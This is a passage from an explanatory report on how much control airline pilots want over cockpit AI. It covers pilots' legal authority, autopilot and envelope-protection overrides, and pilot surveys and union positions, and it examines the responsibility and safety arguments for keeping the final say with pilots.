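# Pilots' demands for control over cockpit AI: override, switching off and gradual introduction

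## What does control mean on an airliner's flight deck?

Two pilots fly an airliner from its flight deck, helped by automation that works the controls for most of a normal flight. Manufacturers, software firms and research institutes now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) to that automation, at first mainly as assistants that gather information and suggest what to do. When researchers ask pilots about such a system, they tend to accept it if it does not act against the pilot's decisions, the pilot can turn it off and airlines introduce it gradually. Pilots also want a say in its design.

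All of these are demands for control. On a flight deck, control can mean the legal right to decide, the physical ability to move the aircraft, or only the pilot's impression of having that ability, and a pilot can have one of these without the others.

### Who decides on a flight

The pilot in command, normally the captain, is legally responsible for the flight and has the final say over its conduct. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes US regulations that define the pilot in command as the person who "has final authority and responsibility for the ...".

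Handling the aircraft is a separate job from having the final say. On each flight, the pilot flying moves the controls or gives the autopilot its instructions. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the flight path, usually works the radio, and speaks up when something looks wrong. *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations* (Puca and Guglieri, 2024), a review of research on flying airliners with one pilot, notes that the two pilots typically share these duties equally. So on roughly half of all flights, the pilot with the final say is not the one at the controls.

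Puca and Guglieri describe how cockpit crews shrank from five people to three and then to two, as electronics took over the work of the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. Some manufacturers and researchers are now studying reduced-crew operations, in which one pilot would be at the controls for part or all of a flight. In a version meant for long flights, both pilots would handle take-off and landing, and one would rest during the cruise. The remaining pilot would have no colleague alongside to question a decision. Under these proposals, automation or ground staff would do much of the absent pilot's work.

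International, European and American rules all give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. Section 2.4 of ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), the current edition of the UN civil aviation agency's rules of the air, provides that the pilot in command "shall have final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats that sentence word for word. In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3, published in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft.

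The American rule lets a pilot in command who faces an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks. ICAO lets the pilot in command depart from its rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". It also makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers a captain who is monitoring while the first officer flies or watching an autopilot.

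These provisions define the pilot's authority in relation to other people and the rules, but they do not require the aircraft's controls to follow every input. A captain can lawfully exceed a speed limit in an emergency, but the aircraft's software may still prevent the captain from banking beyond a set angle. The captain remains responsible in either case, and much of the pilots' objection to being overruled by a machine comes from this mismatch between responsibility and control.

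### The automation already on board

The layers of automation on a flight deck differ in how much they can interfere with a pilot's decisions. Some carry out the pilot's commands, some offer advice, and some limit what the pilot can command.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a target that the crew has chosen, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. If a pilot sets the heading knob to 270 degrees, the aircraft turns west and keeps flying west. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust in the same way, often to hold a chosen speed. Both systems carry out commands, and in their basic modes they don't check whether that heading leads into a thunderstorm.

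The flight management system is the computer that holds the route. The crew enters the flight plan before departure. AviationPros reports in *Universal Avionics Receives EASA Certification for Connected FMS Upgrade* that pilots of some aircraft can also view and change the plan from a tablet, on the ground or in the air. The system uses the plan to calculate a path, speeds and the fuel remaining at each point. It is only advising while the crew just reads those figures. Once a pilot couples the autopilot to the system, the system carries out the plan without further commands. Hours may pass between a command and its effect, so a waypoint mistyped at the gate can later turn the aircraft the wrong way over an ocean.

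In fly-by-wire flight control, computers and electrical signals replace the cables and rods that link the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. On the Airbus A320, which brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988, pushing the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, and the computers work out which surfaces to move and how far. This layer too carries out the pilot's commands, but the pilot specifies only the result and leaves the software to work out how to achieve it. Crews do not switch it off in normal flying, because most of the control surfaces have no other link to the stick.

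Envelope protection is flight-control software that limits commands to keep the aircraft within a set range of speed, angle and load. In normal operation, an A320 has a hard limit of 67 degrees of bank, which the pilot cannot exceed however far they push the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft rely more on soft limits, which the pilot can override with extra force. Airliners with conventional controls, such as the Boeing 737, lack this full set of protections.

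Other systems only advise. The airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and, in ICAO's definition, provides "advice to the pilot". When another aircraft comes too close, the system calls for a climb or a descent, and in most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre. Under operating procedures, pilots are expected to comply at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so the advice carries more weight than the word suggests. Annex 2 still leaves the pilot in command responsible for averting the collision.

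### What AI adds, and how much of it is flying

Autopilots and flight management systems execute predefined functions by fixed logic and with little awareness of context, according to *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert et al., 2025), a review of experimental assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers. Programmers wrote that logic, and engineers can check the code against it. What aviation now calls AI is mostly machine learning, in which engineers train a model on large datasets and the model learns statistical relationships that nobody wrote down as rules.

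This makes certification harder. The Military Aerospace article *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation authorities expect developers to trace every software function to a documented requirement and to show by testing that the software meets it. A trained model's code can't be traced to requirements in this way, so regulators must also examine the training data and how the model behaves in conditions that differ from those data, such as rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor information. A captain is also most likely to need emergency authority in such conditions, so pilots have some reason to want final authority over a learned system even if its average performance is excellent.

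In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by the role it leaves to people. At Level 0, the system processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person's perception, analysis or decision-making. At Level 2, it cooperates with people, taking decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. Much of what developers propose for the cockpit is Level 1 decision support, which offers information or options and leaves both the choice and its execution to the pilot. Such a system can mislead a pilot or waste time, but it cannot steer the aircraft, so the demand that AI must not act against the pilot's decisions matters mainly from Level 2 upward.

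An assistant called HARVIS is one example of decision support. It compares airspeed, glide path and aircraft configuration during an approach with values derived from expert pilots, and suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) when the deviations grow too large. Seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without it in an A320 simulator. Causse and colleagues report that the pilots' go-around decisions became more accurate and timely with HARVIS, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly. They also identified a risk of complacency. This evidence is thin. The other cockpit trials in the review had between three and eight participants, and the reviewers had themselves worked on several of the assistants. COGPIT, a concept from 2003, was designed to do more than advise. Depending on how impaired the pilot was, it would issue alerts, suggest corrections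 or temporarily take control.

Very little of this has reached airline cockpits. Airlines use machine learning for scheduling, route planning, maintenance and inspection, but *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, from Military Aerospace, describes its use in systems that control the aircraft itself as a rare exception. When AOPA reported on the subject, no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a camera-based system from the Swiss firm Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne that spots other aircraft. It is meant for light aircraft with a single pilot, and its certification has been delayed. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later reported that EASA's AI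 programme manager thought an AI-based traffic detection system might be approved in early 2026. No such approval appears to have followed by October 2026.

The examples of cockpit AI for airliners are demonstrations and plans. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, and its maker promises that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI firm Mistral in May, with pilot assistance among the intended uses, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), which supplies navigation data and flight-planning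 software, has announced AI products for commercial aviation, due later in the year, and says that customers can keep "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as they need. The customer is generally the airline, whose pilots may want a different level of control.

The rules are unfinished too. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March, and Ryan found that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a consultation text that covers Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Regulators can already handle individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing certification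 rules do not cover.

Automation can also take over more of a flight without any AI. Brazil's regulator has certified an automatic take-off system for the Embraer E195-E2. Once the pilots have advanced the thrust levers, the software controls pitch and bank through take-off and the initial climb, while the pilots still steer on the runway. The AVweb article *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* calls the system software-based and does not describe it as AI. A pilot who objects to a machine acting on its own has as much reason to ask about this system as about a neural network. Since hardly any airline pilots have flown with certified AI, their conditions for it must draw largely on their experience with older automation.

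### When the pilot wants to go right

Suppose the stored route bends left and the autopilot starts a left turn, but the pilot flying sees a storm cell on that side and wants to go right. The simplest remedy is to select a new heading, and the autopilot then turns right. Pilots control automated aircraft this way all the time, without overriding the autopilot.

Suppose the pilot pushes the stick to the right instead. In machine override, the automation prevents, reverses or replaces the pilot's command, so the aircraft keeps turning left, or starts to turn right before the automation brings it back. In pilot override, the pilot's input prevails and the automation remains available. The aircraft turns right while the autopilot stays on, and the autopilot may resume its course when the pilot lets go.

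The pilot can also press the disconnect button, which turns the function off. This is called disengagement. To turn the aircraft right, the pilot then has to fly the turn by hand. Reversion refers to the resulting state of the aircraft and the tasks that return to the crew. In an A320 with the autopilot off, the fly-by-wire computers still interpret the pilot's stick inputs, envelope protection still limits them, and the autothrottle may still be setting thrust. A demand to be able to "switch off the AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which function is meant and who or what does the work afterwards.

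These categories overlap on real aircraft. On many airliners, a firm enough push on the controls disconnects the autopilot, so a pilot who tries to override it ends up disengaging it. A pilot who does not notice the disconnection will still expect the autopilot's help.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Whether a pilot can change what the aircraft does depends on the machine and the situation, whereas the sense of control is the person's feeling of causing, and being able to change, what a system does. A pilot who sits back while the autopilot flies a programmed arrival may feel like a passenger, yet can take over within seconds. The opposite case is harder to notice. A pilot who picks one of three diversion airports offered by an assistant may feel fully in charge of the choice, although the software has already discarded a fourth that the pilot would have preferred. The software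 has not overridden the pilot, and an off switch would not have helped unless the pilot had some reason to suspect the list.

Actual control therefore depends partly on knowing when to use the override. A pilot with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its abilities justify. If a go-around assistant is dependable in steady wind but poor in wind shear, that pilot follows it readily in steady wind and checks it closely in wind shear. EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. A pilot who trusts too much leaves the override unused when the system is wrong, while one who trusts too little overrides it when it is right, a mistake that a working override makes easier. EASA's paper accordingly holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, responsibility, alerting and recovery alongside override as parts of a workable human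 role.

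## What do pilots say they want from AI in the cockpit?

Pilots want the final say over what AI does on their flight deck. This demand appears in most studies of their views, and in the one survey that measured it, only two of 220 pilots disagreed. Calls for an off switch and for pilots to have a role in design come more from researchers and unions than from pilots' own answers, and few pilots have explicitly asked for AI to be introduced gradually.

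The evidence comes from interviews with small groups, two online surveys and position papers from pilots' unions. Hardly any respondents had used the kind of AI they were judging.

### The final say and a forbidden area

The closest look at pilots' reasons comes from a 2021 paper, *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, for which Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed only four experienced pilots, for about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots with a fighter background, two of whom also regularly tested passenger aircraft, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. The interviewers asked the pilots how crew members cooperate, how they had experienced automation and what they thought of AI. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes (thematic analysis). They were looking for the motives behind the pilots' words, so some of their findings are interpretation.

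All four pilots were open to AI in principle. They could imagine it helping diagnose a fault or suggesting what to do in a complicated situation. But they bear full responsibility for the flight, and they insisted on having the final say over the automation and the freedom to do whatever safety required. One wanted to be involved "before my aircraft does anything automatically", so that he could intervene at any time.

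Another pilot remembered a project whose engineers wanted the system to override the pilot if the aircraft was about to enter a no-fly area. He told them that it could support the pilot's decision with a warning but must never keep the aircraft out, because the mission might lie inside the area. His reason was military and doesn't apply to airline captains, but an airline crew with a fire on board might need to cross a no-fly area to reach the nearest runway, and the software would have to account for that.

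The worry about authority came from how these pilots saw their role. Procedures and checklists cover most failures, and the pilots said they had no trouble following them. They thought their own contribution came in the rare cases that a checklist doesn't fit, when the captain may deviate from it. One said that a checklist is "not the panacea". A system that prevented captains from deviating would take away the part of the job that the pilots considered hardest to automate.

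### Clumsy automation

The four pilots complained more about AI that is "not really intelligent" than about losing authority. They meant systems that cannot follow a changing situation or work out what the pilot is trying to do. One had tried a research prototype that failed to anticipate events, and said he would throw a human co-pilot like that off his flight deck.

Zhang and colleagues connect this to what the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called clumsy automation, which reduces work when the crew has little to do and adds work when the crew is already busy. A pilot in the study gave the example of alerts set up for a planned mission. If the mission changes in the air, the alerts no longer fit, and the pilot has to dismiss them or give the system new information when already busy.

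An assistant of this kind never overrules anybody, so the right to overrule it is of little help. The pilot needs it to be quiet, or to understand the new plan. This goes some way to explaining why the five design guidelines that Zhang and colleagues drew from the interviews cover much more than override. They differ in how directly they follow from what the pilots said:

- Imperfect AI must not increase workload. The pilots came close to saying this themselves, since they welcomed AI on condition that it did not become a burden.
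- Pilots must be able to form expectations about the system and check them against feedback. The researchers inferred this from the way pilots read instruments. One described checking only that the hydraulic pressure was in the green range, without interpreting the number.
- The system should explain itself when its output differs from what the pilot expected. One pilot asked for this, because he wanted to know why a system advised something he would not have done.
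- Pilots should be able to express their intentions without effort. This is the researchers' remedy for the systems that misread what pilots were doing.
- Pilots should be able to bypass, disengage or overwrite any AI function without effort. The pilots had asked for the final say and the chance to intervene, and the researchers turned this into a requirement for disengagement.

The last step is reasonable, but an override would also give pilots the final say, without an off switch. None of the pilots quoted in the study asked for an off switch. The five guidelines don't address how quickly airlines should introduce AI.

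Zhang and colleagues were confident that a larger sample would have produced similar results, because all four pilots shared the same main concern. Their agreement is weak evidence for this, since the four men had such similar careers. Test pilots work with prototypes, so they know a lot about the mistakes designers make, but they may also expect less of new systems than airline pilots would.

Interviews with a larger group of pilots at the University of Melbourne raised some of the same worries. *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit?* (Sear, Mattioli and colleagues, 2021) describes a project, then still under way, to interview dozens of pilots about voice assistants similar to Alexa. The pilots wondered whether an assistant might speak up at a moment that needed their full attention. Human co-pilots pick up on a colleague's mood and know when to keep quiet. Pilots also asked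 how they would check or remember what the assistant had told them, and who would have access to its conversation logs. If an assistant can report a pilot to the employer, an override on the flight deck does not settle who controls that information.

Sear and colleagues do not mention any pilot asking for an override or an off switch. The recommendation that designers involve pilots at the core of the work is their own. The project also set out to look for worries, as its stated aim on the University of Melbourne web page *From Pockets to Cockpits* is a first dataset on "the cultural anxieties generated by AI in aviation".

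### How many pilots want to be able to override AI?

Interviews with so few people cannot show how common a view is. For *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 pilots online from November 2024 to the end of August 2025. Three-quarters were airline captains or first officers, and 12% were flight instructors. About 40% had flown more than 10,000 hours.

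The table gives the answers as rounded percentages. The pilots answered on a five-point scale, and "yes" and "no" each combine two of its points. The last column shows the figure Miller and colleagues give in their text.

| What the question asked | Yes | Neutral | No | Figure in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important to be able to override AI and stay informed and engaged? | 93 | 6 | 1 | 99 |
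| Is training on the specific AI system important? | 83 | 13 | 5 | 95.5 |
| Is it important to understand how AI makes decisions? | 79 | 15 | 6 | 94 |
| Do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52 | 29 | 19 | 52 |
| Are you confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 35 | 39 | 27 | 73 |
| Are you confident in the safety and reliability of AI? | 33 | 39 | 29 | 71 |
| Would you trust AI to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25 | 39 | 36 | 25 |
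| Would you trust an AI decision as much as a human one? | 17 | 36 | 47 | 17 |

On five of the eight questions, Miller and colleagues counted neutral answers as support. This makes little difference for override, where 93% is overwhelming anyway, but it reverses the result for confidence in AI. Only a third of the pilots were confident that AI is safe and reliable, while the paper's text puts the figure at 71%.

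The override question also has flaws. It asked about overriding AI and about staying informed and engaged in a single sentence, so a pilot who cared only about being kept informed would also have answered yes. It mentioned no drawbacks, so pilots did not have to weigh the override against, for example, a system that could stop an exhausted crew from flying into a hill. The question about preventing a mistake without the pilot's intervention comes closest to that choice, and the largest group of pilots was undecided on it. A yes to an override also doesn't show whether the pilot wants actual control or would be content with a sense of control. Finding that out takes an experiment.

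It is also unclear what the pilots understood by AI. The survey's introduction gave, as an example of AI, the ground proximity warning system, which warns the crew when the aircraft is getting dangerously close to terrain. This system has little in common with a machine-learning assistant. Only 61% of the pilots saw a clear distinction between automated systems and AI. Some of the 52% who trusted AI to assist them may have been thinking of a warning system they had used for years.

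Even so, pilots also said in open interviews that they wanted to overrule AI, so this wish is unlikely to be a product of one badly worded question. The 32 pilots from four German airlines in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) also wanted to control the AI and make it fit their own intentions.

### What pilots said after trying a prototype

Most studies ask pilots to imagine a system, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, interviewed 13 pilots who had just tried one in virtual reality. The pilots worked through the preflight checklist of a Black Hawk military helicopter. A sensor on the forehead tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software used this to estimate the load on the pilot's memory, attention and perception. A language model then set how much guidance to give and whether to give it as text, speech or a virtual hand that pointed at the right control.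 The pilots ranged from recreational fliers to fighter pilots, and two were Black Hawk professionals.

Wen and colleagues report that participants agreed such systems should support human control and never replace it. One of the Black Hawk pilots said that they "should always defer to the pilot's judgment", especially in emergency landings and combat. Another participant was happy for the system to monitor variables and send notifications as long as the pilot stayed in command, but feared that pilots would get used to having decisions made for them, react more slowly and panic if the system failed. The researchers quote only these two pilots on the point. The pilots had little reason to worry about being overruled by the prototype, which could only give advice about a checklist on the ground.

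Pilots also wanted to keep the paper checklist so that the crew could still do the job if the system malfunctioned.

Eight of the pilots had also worked through the checklist under different conditions, and they made about a third fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made pilots complacent. Yet the participants generally liked the system, and one praised how it helped them recover from mistakes. A virtual-reality study of eight people can't establish whether such guidance causes errors, but the results suggest some caution about what pilots say they want, because pilots can like a system and still make more errors with it.

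### Would professionals accept an automatic go-around?

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about an AI system that acts on its own. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports the answers of 231 respondents, whom the agency reached mainly through its AI community and online channels before the survey closed in January 2024. They were mostly senior people from technical fields, 17% worked in regulation, and all had some connection to AI. The survey's percentages therefore cover the views of engineers and officials as well as pilots.

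The respondents rated eight invented cases on a scale from 1 to 7. In one, they imagined being a pilot on approach with an AI assistant that continuously estimates how likely it is that the landing will have to be abandoned. When the estimate is about to cross a threshold, the assistant sounds a warning and starts the go-around by itself, but the pilot can override it.

Half of those who answered the question on acceptance would accept, at least tentatively, an AI that would "automatically take over" in a challenging situation, while 34% would not and the rest had no opinion. More people, about 60%, said they were comfortable with the system. The wording may account for part of the gap, since only the question on acceptance mentioned the AI taking over.

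A pilot override did not satisfy everyone. Berlenga sorted the objections of those who refused, and the largest group, with 49 mentions, called for human oversight. Another 35 concerned accountability, and 12 concerned human command and control. One respondent argued that a pilot may be right to continue an approach with one limit exceeded if there is enough margin to correct it, and that an automatic system would only produce more go-arounds. Another asked who would be to blame if the manoeuvre killed people.

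Some of the refusals probably have to do with timing. In this case the pilot can stop the manoeuvre only after the machine has begun it, close to the ground and with seconds to decide. The test pilot who wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything was asking for more than an override, which lets a pilot reverse an action that has already begun.

Respondents gave their lowest trust score in any case involving pilots, an average of 3.86 out of 7, to a system that would monitor a pilot's body to estimate workload. One respondent predicted that the idea would be finished as soon as pilots learned that their employer could use the data against them. AdaptiveCoPilot depends on this kind of monitoring. The Melbourne pilots had a similar concern about conversation logs. In both cases, a pilot would want control over the data as well as the aircraft.

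### What the pilots' unions demand

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European airline pilots, and its worldwide counterpart, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), set out rules for giving pilots the final say in their 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. An AI system may present options to a pilot but never a fixed outcome. The pilot chooses among the options or rejects them all, and starts any action that follows. If an AI system feeds other automation, the pilot must be able to override that automation too.

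Suppose a passenger falls ill and the crew needs to divert. Under these rules, an assistant could list three airports, show how it selected them and give a confidence level for each. It could not load a route to the nearest one and turn the aircraft on its own. After the captain picked an airport and told the autopilot to fly there, the captain would still need to be able to overrule it along the way.

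The unions' demands are stricter than those of some individual pilots. EASA's imagined go-around assistant would break the unions' rule because it starts the manoeuvre itself, even though the pilot can override it. Half of Berlenga's respondents would have accepted it. The rule about options is also hard to apply when there is only one sensible action. A system that recommends a go-around leaves the decision to the pilot but gives only one option, and the position paper does not cover that case.

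ECA and IFALPA give two main reasons for demanding control. First, people who remain accountable for a decision need a matching degree of control over it. Second, if an AI system shared in decisions, it might be unclear where the pilot's liability ended, which could tempt people to act to shift blame rather than to get the best outcome. When professionals in Berlenga's survey were asked about a controller teamed with an AI system, 34% held the organisation that deployed it primarily responsible and 13% the human user, whereas the law places much more responsibility on the pilot in command.

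The unions also want regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system, and they consider "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board. Taken literally, this would keep many machine-learning models off the flight deck, because nobody can fully trace how they reach an output. Pilots surveyed by Miller and colleagues said it is important to understand how AI makes decisions, which is a much weaker demand than a ban on systems that are hard to explain.

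A second paper from August 2025, the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport and as a check on automated systems that fail or behave unpredictably. The association calls the pilot irreplaceable and wants automation to assist human decisions rather than replace them.

Unions have reasons besides safety to want pilots to keep control. Their members' jobs depend on how many pilots an airliner needs, and an AI that could decide and act alone would strengthen the case for flying with fewer. Rules that reserve every decision and action for a pilot also protect those jobs. ECA and IFALPA have a financial interest in data too, since they want AI developers to use data from pilots' flights only with the pilots' collective consent and under an agreement that pays them for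 its commercial value. These interests do not make the argument about responsibility wrong, but the papers are negotiating positions and do not show how many pilots hold each view. Suspicion about staffing extends beyond unions. One of Berlenga's respondents expected managers to adopt "pretend solutions" to cut wages and personnel.

### Do pilots ask for gradual introduction?

Direct requests are rare. The clearest remarks come from *Examining the Future of Automation in Commercialized Flight* (Bliss and Wise, 2023), which is based on interviews with 15 US airline pilots about airliners with no pilot on board. About six said that cargo aircraft would come first and help build a record of safe flights. One described the sequence as "cargo first and then go to one pilot in the cockpit".

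The interviewers had asked what it would take for customers to trust automation, so the pilots were predicting how the industry might win over passengers, not setting a condition for their own consent. The pilot who described the sequence said that trust would come with time, but had said one question earlier that passengers would never trust a fully autonomous aircraft. A pilot who thinks that cargo should come first also may not want the later steps, since attitudes to reduced-crew operations are a separate matter.

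Other evidence suggests caution, though not quite a demand for small steps. All four pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues thought that AI was far from ready for the flight deck, and one expected that it "will take time". One of the many suggestions that professionals made to EASA was to give AI only those roles in which a failure would have a minor effect on safety or none. A gradual introduction could naturally start there, but the suggestion may not have come from a pilot. Berlenga concludes that people in aviation still need time and experience to become familiar with AI.

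ECA and IFALPA want the people who operate a system to understand it fully, and want oversight and control in place, before it enters service. An airline could meet both conditions and still switch everything on in a single day. The survey by Miller and colleagues found strong support for training on specific systems, but this too concerns preparation rather than the pace of introduction. A case for gradual introduction will therefore have to rest mainly on its effects on safety and trust.

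There is somewhat better evidence that pilots want a say in design. Professionals told EASA that it should set up ways to hear from them directly and involve operational teams early, and the European Cockpit Association wants airlines' safety management systems to draw on pilots' experience. But explicit calls to involve pilots in designing cockpit AI come mainly from researchers, including Zhang and colleagues and the Melbourne group.

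### Pilots who want more automation

Many of these pilots like technology. Several in the Melbourne interviews used voice assistants at home, and some had built their own automatic systems, for example to open the garage door. In the cockpit, they wanted an assistant to monitor the weather from several sources in real time and combine scattered systems in one interface. They thought it could be crucial on single-pilot flights by taking over enough mental work to free the pilot for safety-critical tasks.

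*The Value of Digital Flight Assistants* (Mattioli, 2022), a later account from the same project, reports that the pilots regarded the assistants as teammates who would generally be untrustworthy but very helpful in the right circumstances. They expected most humans to disappear from the cockpit eventually, and imagined that an assistant might at least be someone to talk to.

The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed agreed that automation had made flying safer and their work easier. One called it "a dream" as long as everything goes to plan, but he said the trouble begins when the plan changes and the automation can't keep up.

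Even pilotless airliners had some appeal for the American pilots. Eleven of the 15 expected a better home life because they would work from the ground, and seven mentioned less fatigue and crossing fewer time zones. One thought computers might handle risk better than people, because so many accident investigations find human error, but also recalled crews who had saved an aircraft from its automation. Thirteen trusted human judgement more than a computer's.

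Nine of the 15 said a major concern was being unable to physically control the aircraft. One gave an example from present-day flying in which a controller assigns a speed of 180 knots, the wind shifts, and the computer fails to adjust. Unless the pilot steps in, the aircraft closes on the one ahead. Despite the shorter absences, 12 said they would have chosen another career had they known they would be flying from a desk.

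## Why does control matter to pilots, and does having it change how they use automation?

Pilots' insistence on the final say rests on two arguments. The first is that, in fairness, whoever is responsible for a flight should be able to influence how it goes. The second is that safety requires someone on board who is free to depart from the plan, because nobody can plan for every situation. Both are arguments for actual control, but the experiments on the subject mostly measure the sense of control or people's willingness to use a system, and few of them involve pilots.

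### The argument from responsibility

The fairness argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The pilot in command answers for the outcome of the flight.
2. Nobody should have to answer for something they could not influence.
3. The pilot in command must therefore be able to influence whatever affects the outcome, including the automation.

The first premise is a matter of law, and Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that American courts have consistently upheld it. In her view, automation has taken over much of the control, but the pilot's responsibility has stayed the same.

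The second premise depends on what counts as influence. A captain is responsible for a landing that the first officer flies, which seems fair because the captain can watch, object and take over. Influence in this sense means the pilot can notice a problem and step in in time. That takes more than a working override, but it doesn't require the pilot to approve every action in advance.

The premises show only that pilots' responsibility and control should match. Designers can achieve this by giving pilots more control, but the law can also achieve it by holding them responsible for less, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone.

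Elish gives a reason to doubt that the second will happen. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest operator, who takes the blame when a complex system fails and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example from aviation is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped protecting against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer classed the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning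 returned. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the crew got from the aircraft's systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less space to the fact that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish thinks certification encourages blaming the pilots. Under the standards she cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does that but the crew is confused, only the pilots have failed on paper.

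The case of flight 447 supports the complaint about blame better than the demand for an override. The autopilot was off and the stall protection was gone, so the crew had more direct control than on a normal flight. But they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, and an additional right to override it would not have helped them.

Elish is also writing about public perceptions, mainly American ones, not legal liability. She offers a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and newspapers blamed the computer. Its operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became widely known, the fault already lay with the manufacturer.

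### Could the maker share the responsibility?

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on Elish's own example, the crash of flight 447. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, but the appeal court's presiding judge said the lower court had failed to consider the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had argued that Airbus underestimated the danger of certain equipment failures and did not tell airlines how pilots should handle them, and that Air France had not trained its crews adequately, as dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000,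 and both plan to appeal.

So a court can hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible even when the pilots made the fatal inputs. This weakens the argument that pilots' responsibility entitles them to control, because a pilot who isn't responsible for what the automation does has less claim to control it.

Pilots can reasonably reply that the ruling came 17 years after the crash and may be overturned. A captain who survived such an accident could spend that long under suspicion. Shared liability could also reduce pilots' control, because a manufacturer that is liable for its system has a reason to stop pilots from interfering with it. And a conviction only determines who is punished after a crash, which doesn't help the people on board.

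The argument from responsibility therefore shows that it is unfair to give pilots all the blame and only some of the control, but not that they should get more control. Whether they should depends largely on whether flights are safer when they do.

### Situations nobody planned for

Elish points out that no one can program an autopilot or a machine-learning system for every event, and that most accidents involve a combination of circumstances nobody anticipated. For safety, someone must therefore be free to depart from the plan, and the pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues saw doing so as their main contribution.

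The argument also assumes that a person will do better than the machine in an unplanned situation. Elish's other main case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, shows how this assumption can be wrong. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. About a third of the uranium core melted. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

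The operators overrode a safety system that was responding correctly, but they had bad information. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. The automation wasn't handling everything either, since nobody had planned for the jammed valve together with other valves that a crew had left closed two days earlier.

A pilot who is free to depart from the plan in an exceptional situation is also free to do so in an ordinary one that looks exceptional. Whether this freedom makes flying safer depends on how often pilots correct the automation's errors, how often they make things worse when it had the flight under control, and how well the aircraft helps them tell these situations apart.

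The fairness argument for pilot control can hold without the safety argument, and vice versa. If the law made manufacturers liable for everything their systems did, pilots would lose the fairness argument but keep the safety one. If an AI system handled novel emergencies better than crews do, the safety argument would fail, but a captain still liable for its mistakes would have a legitimate complaint about fairness.

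### Measuring the sense of control

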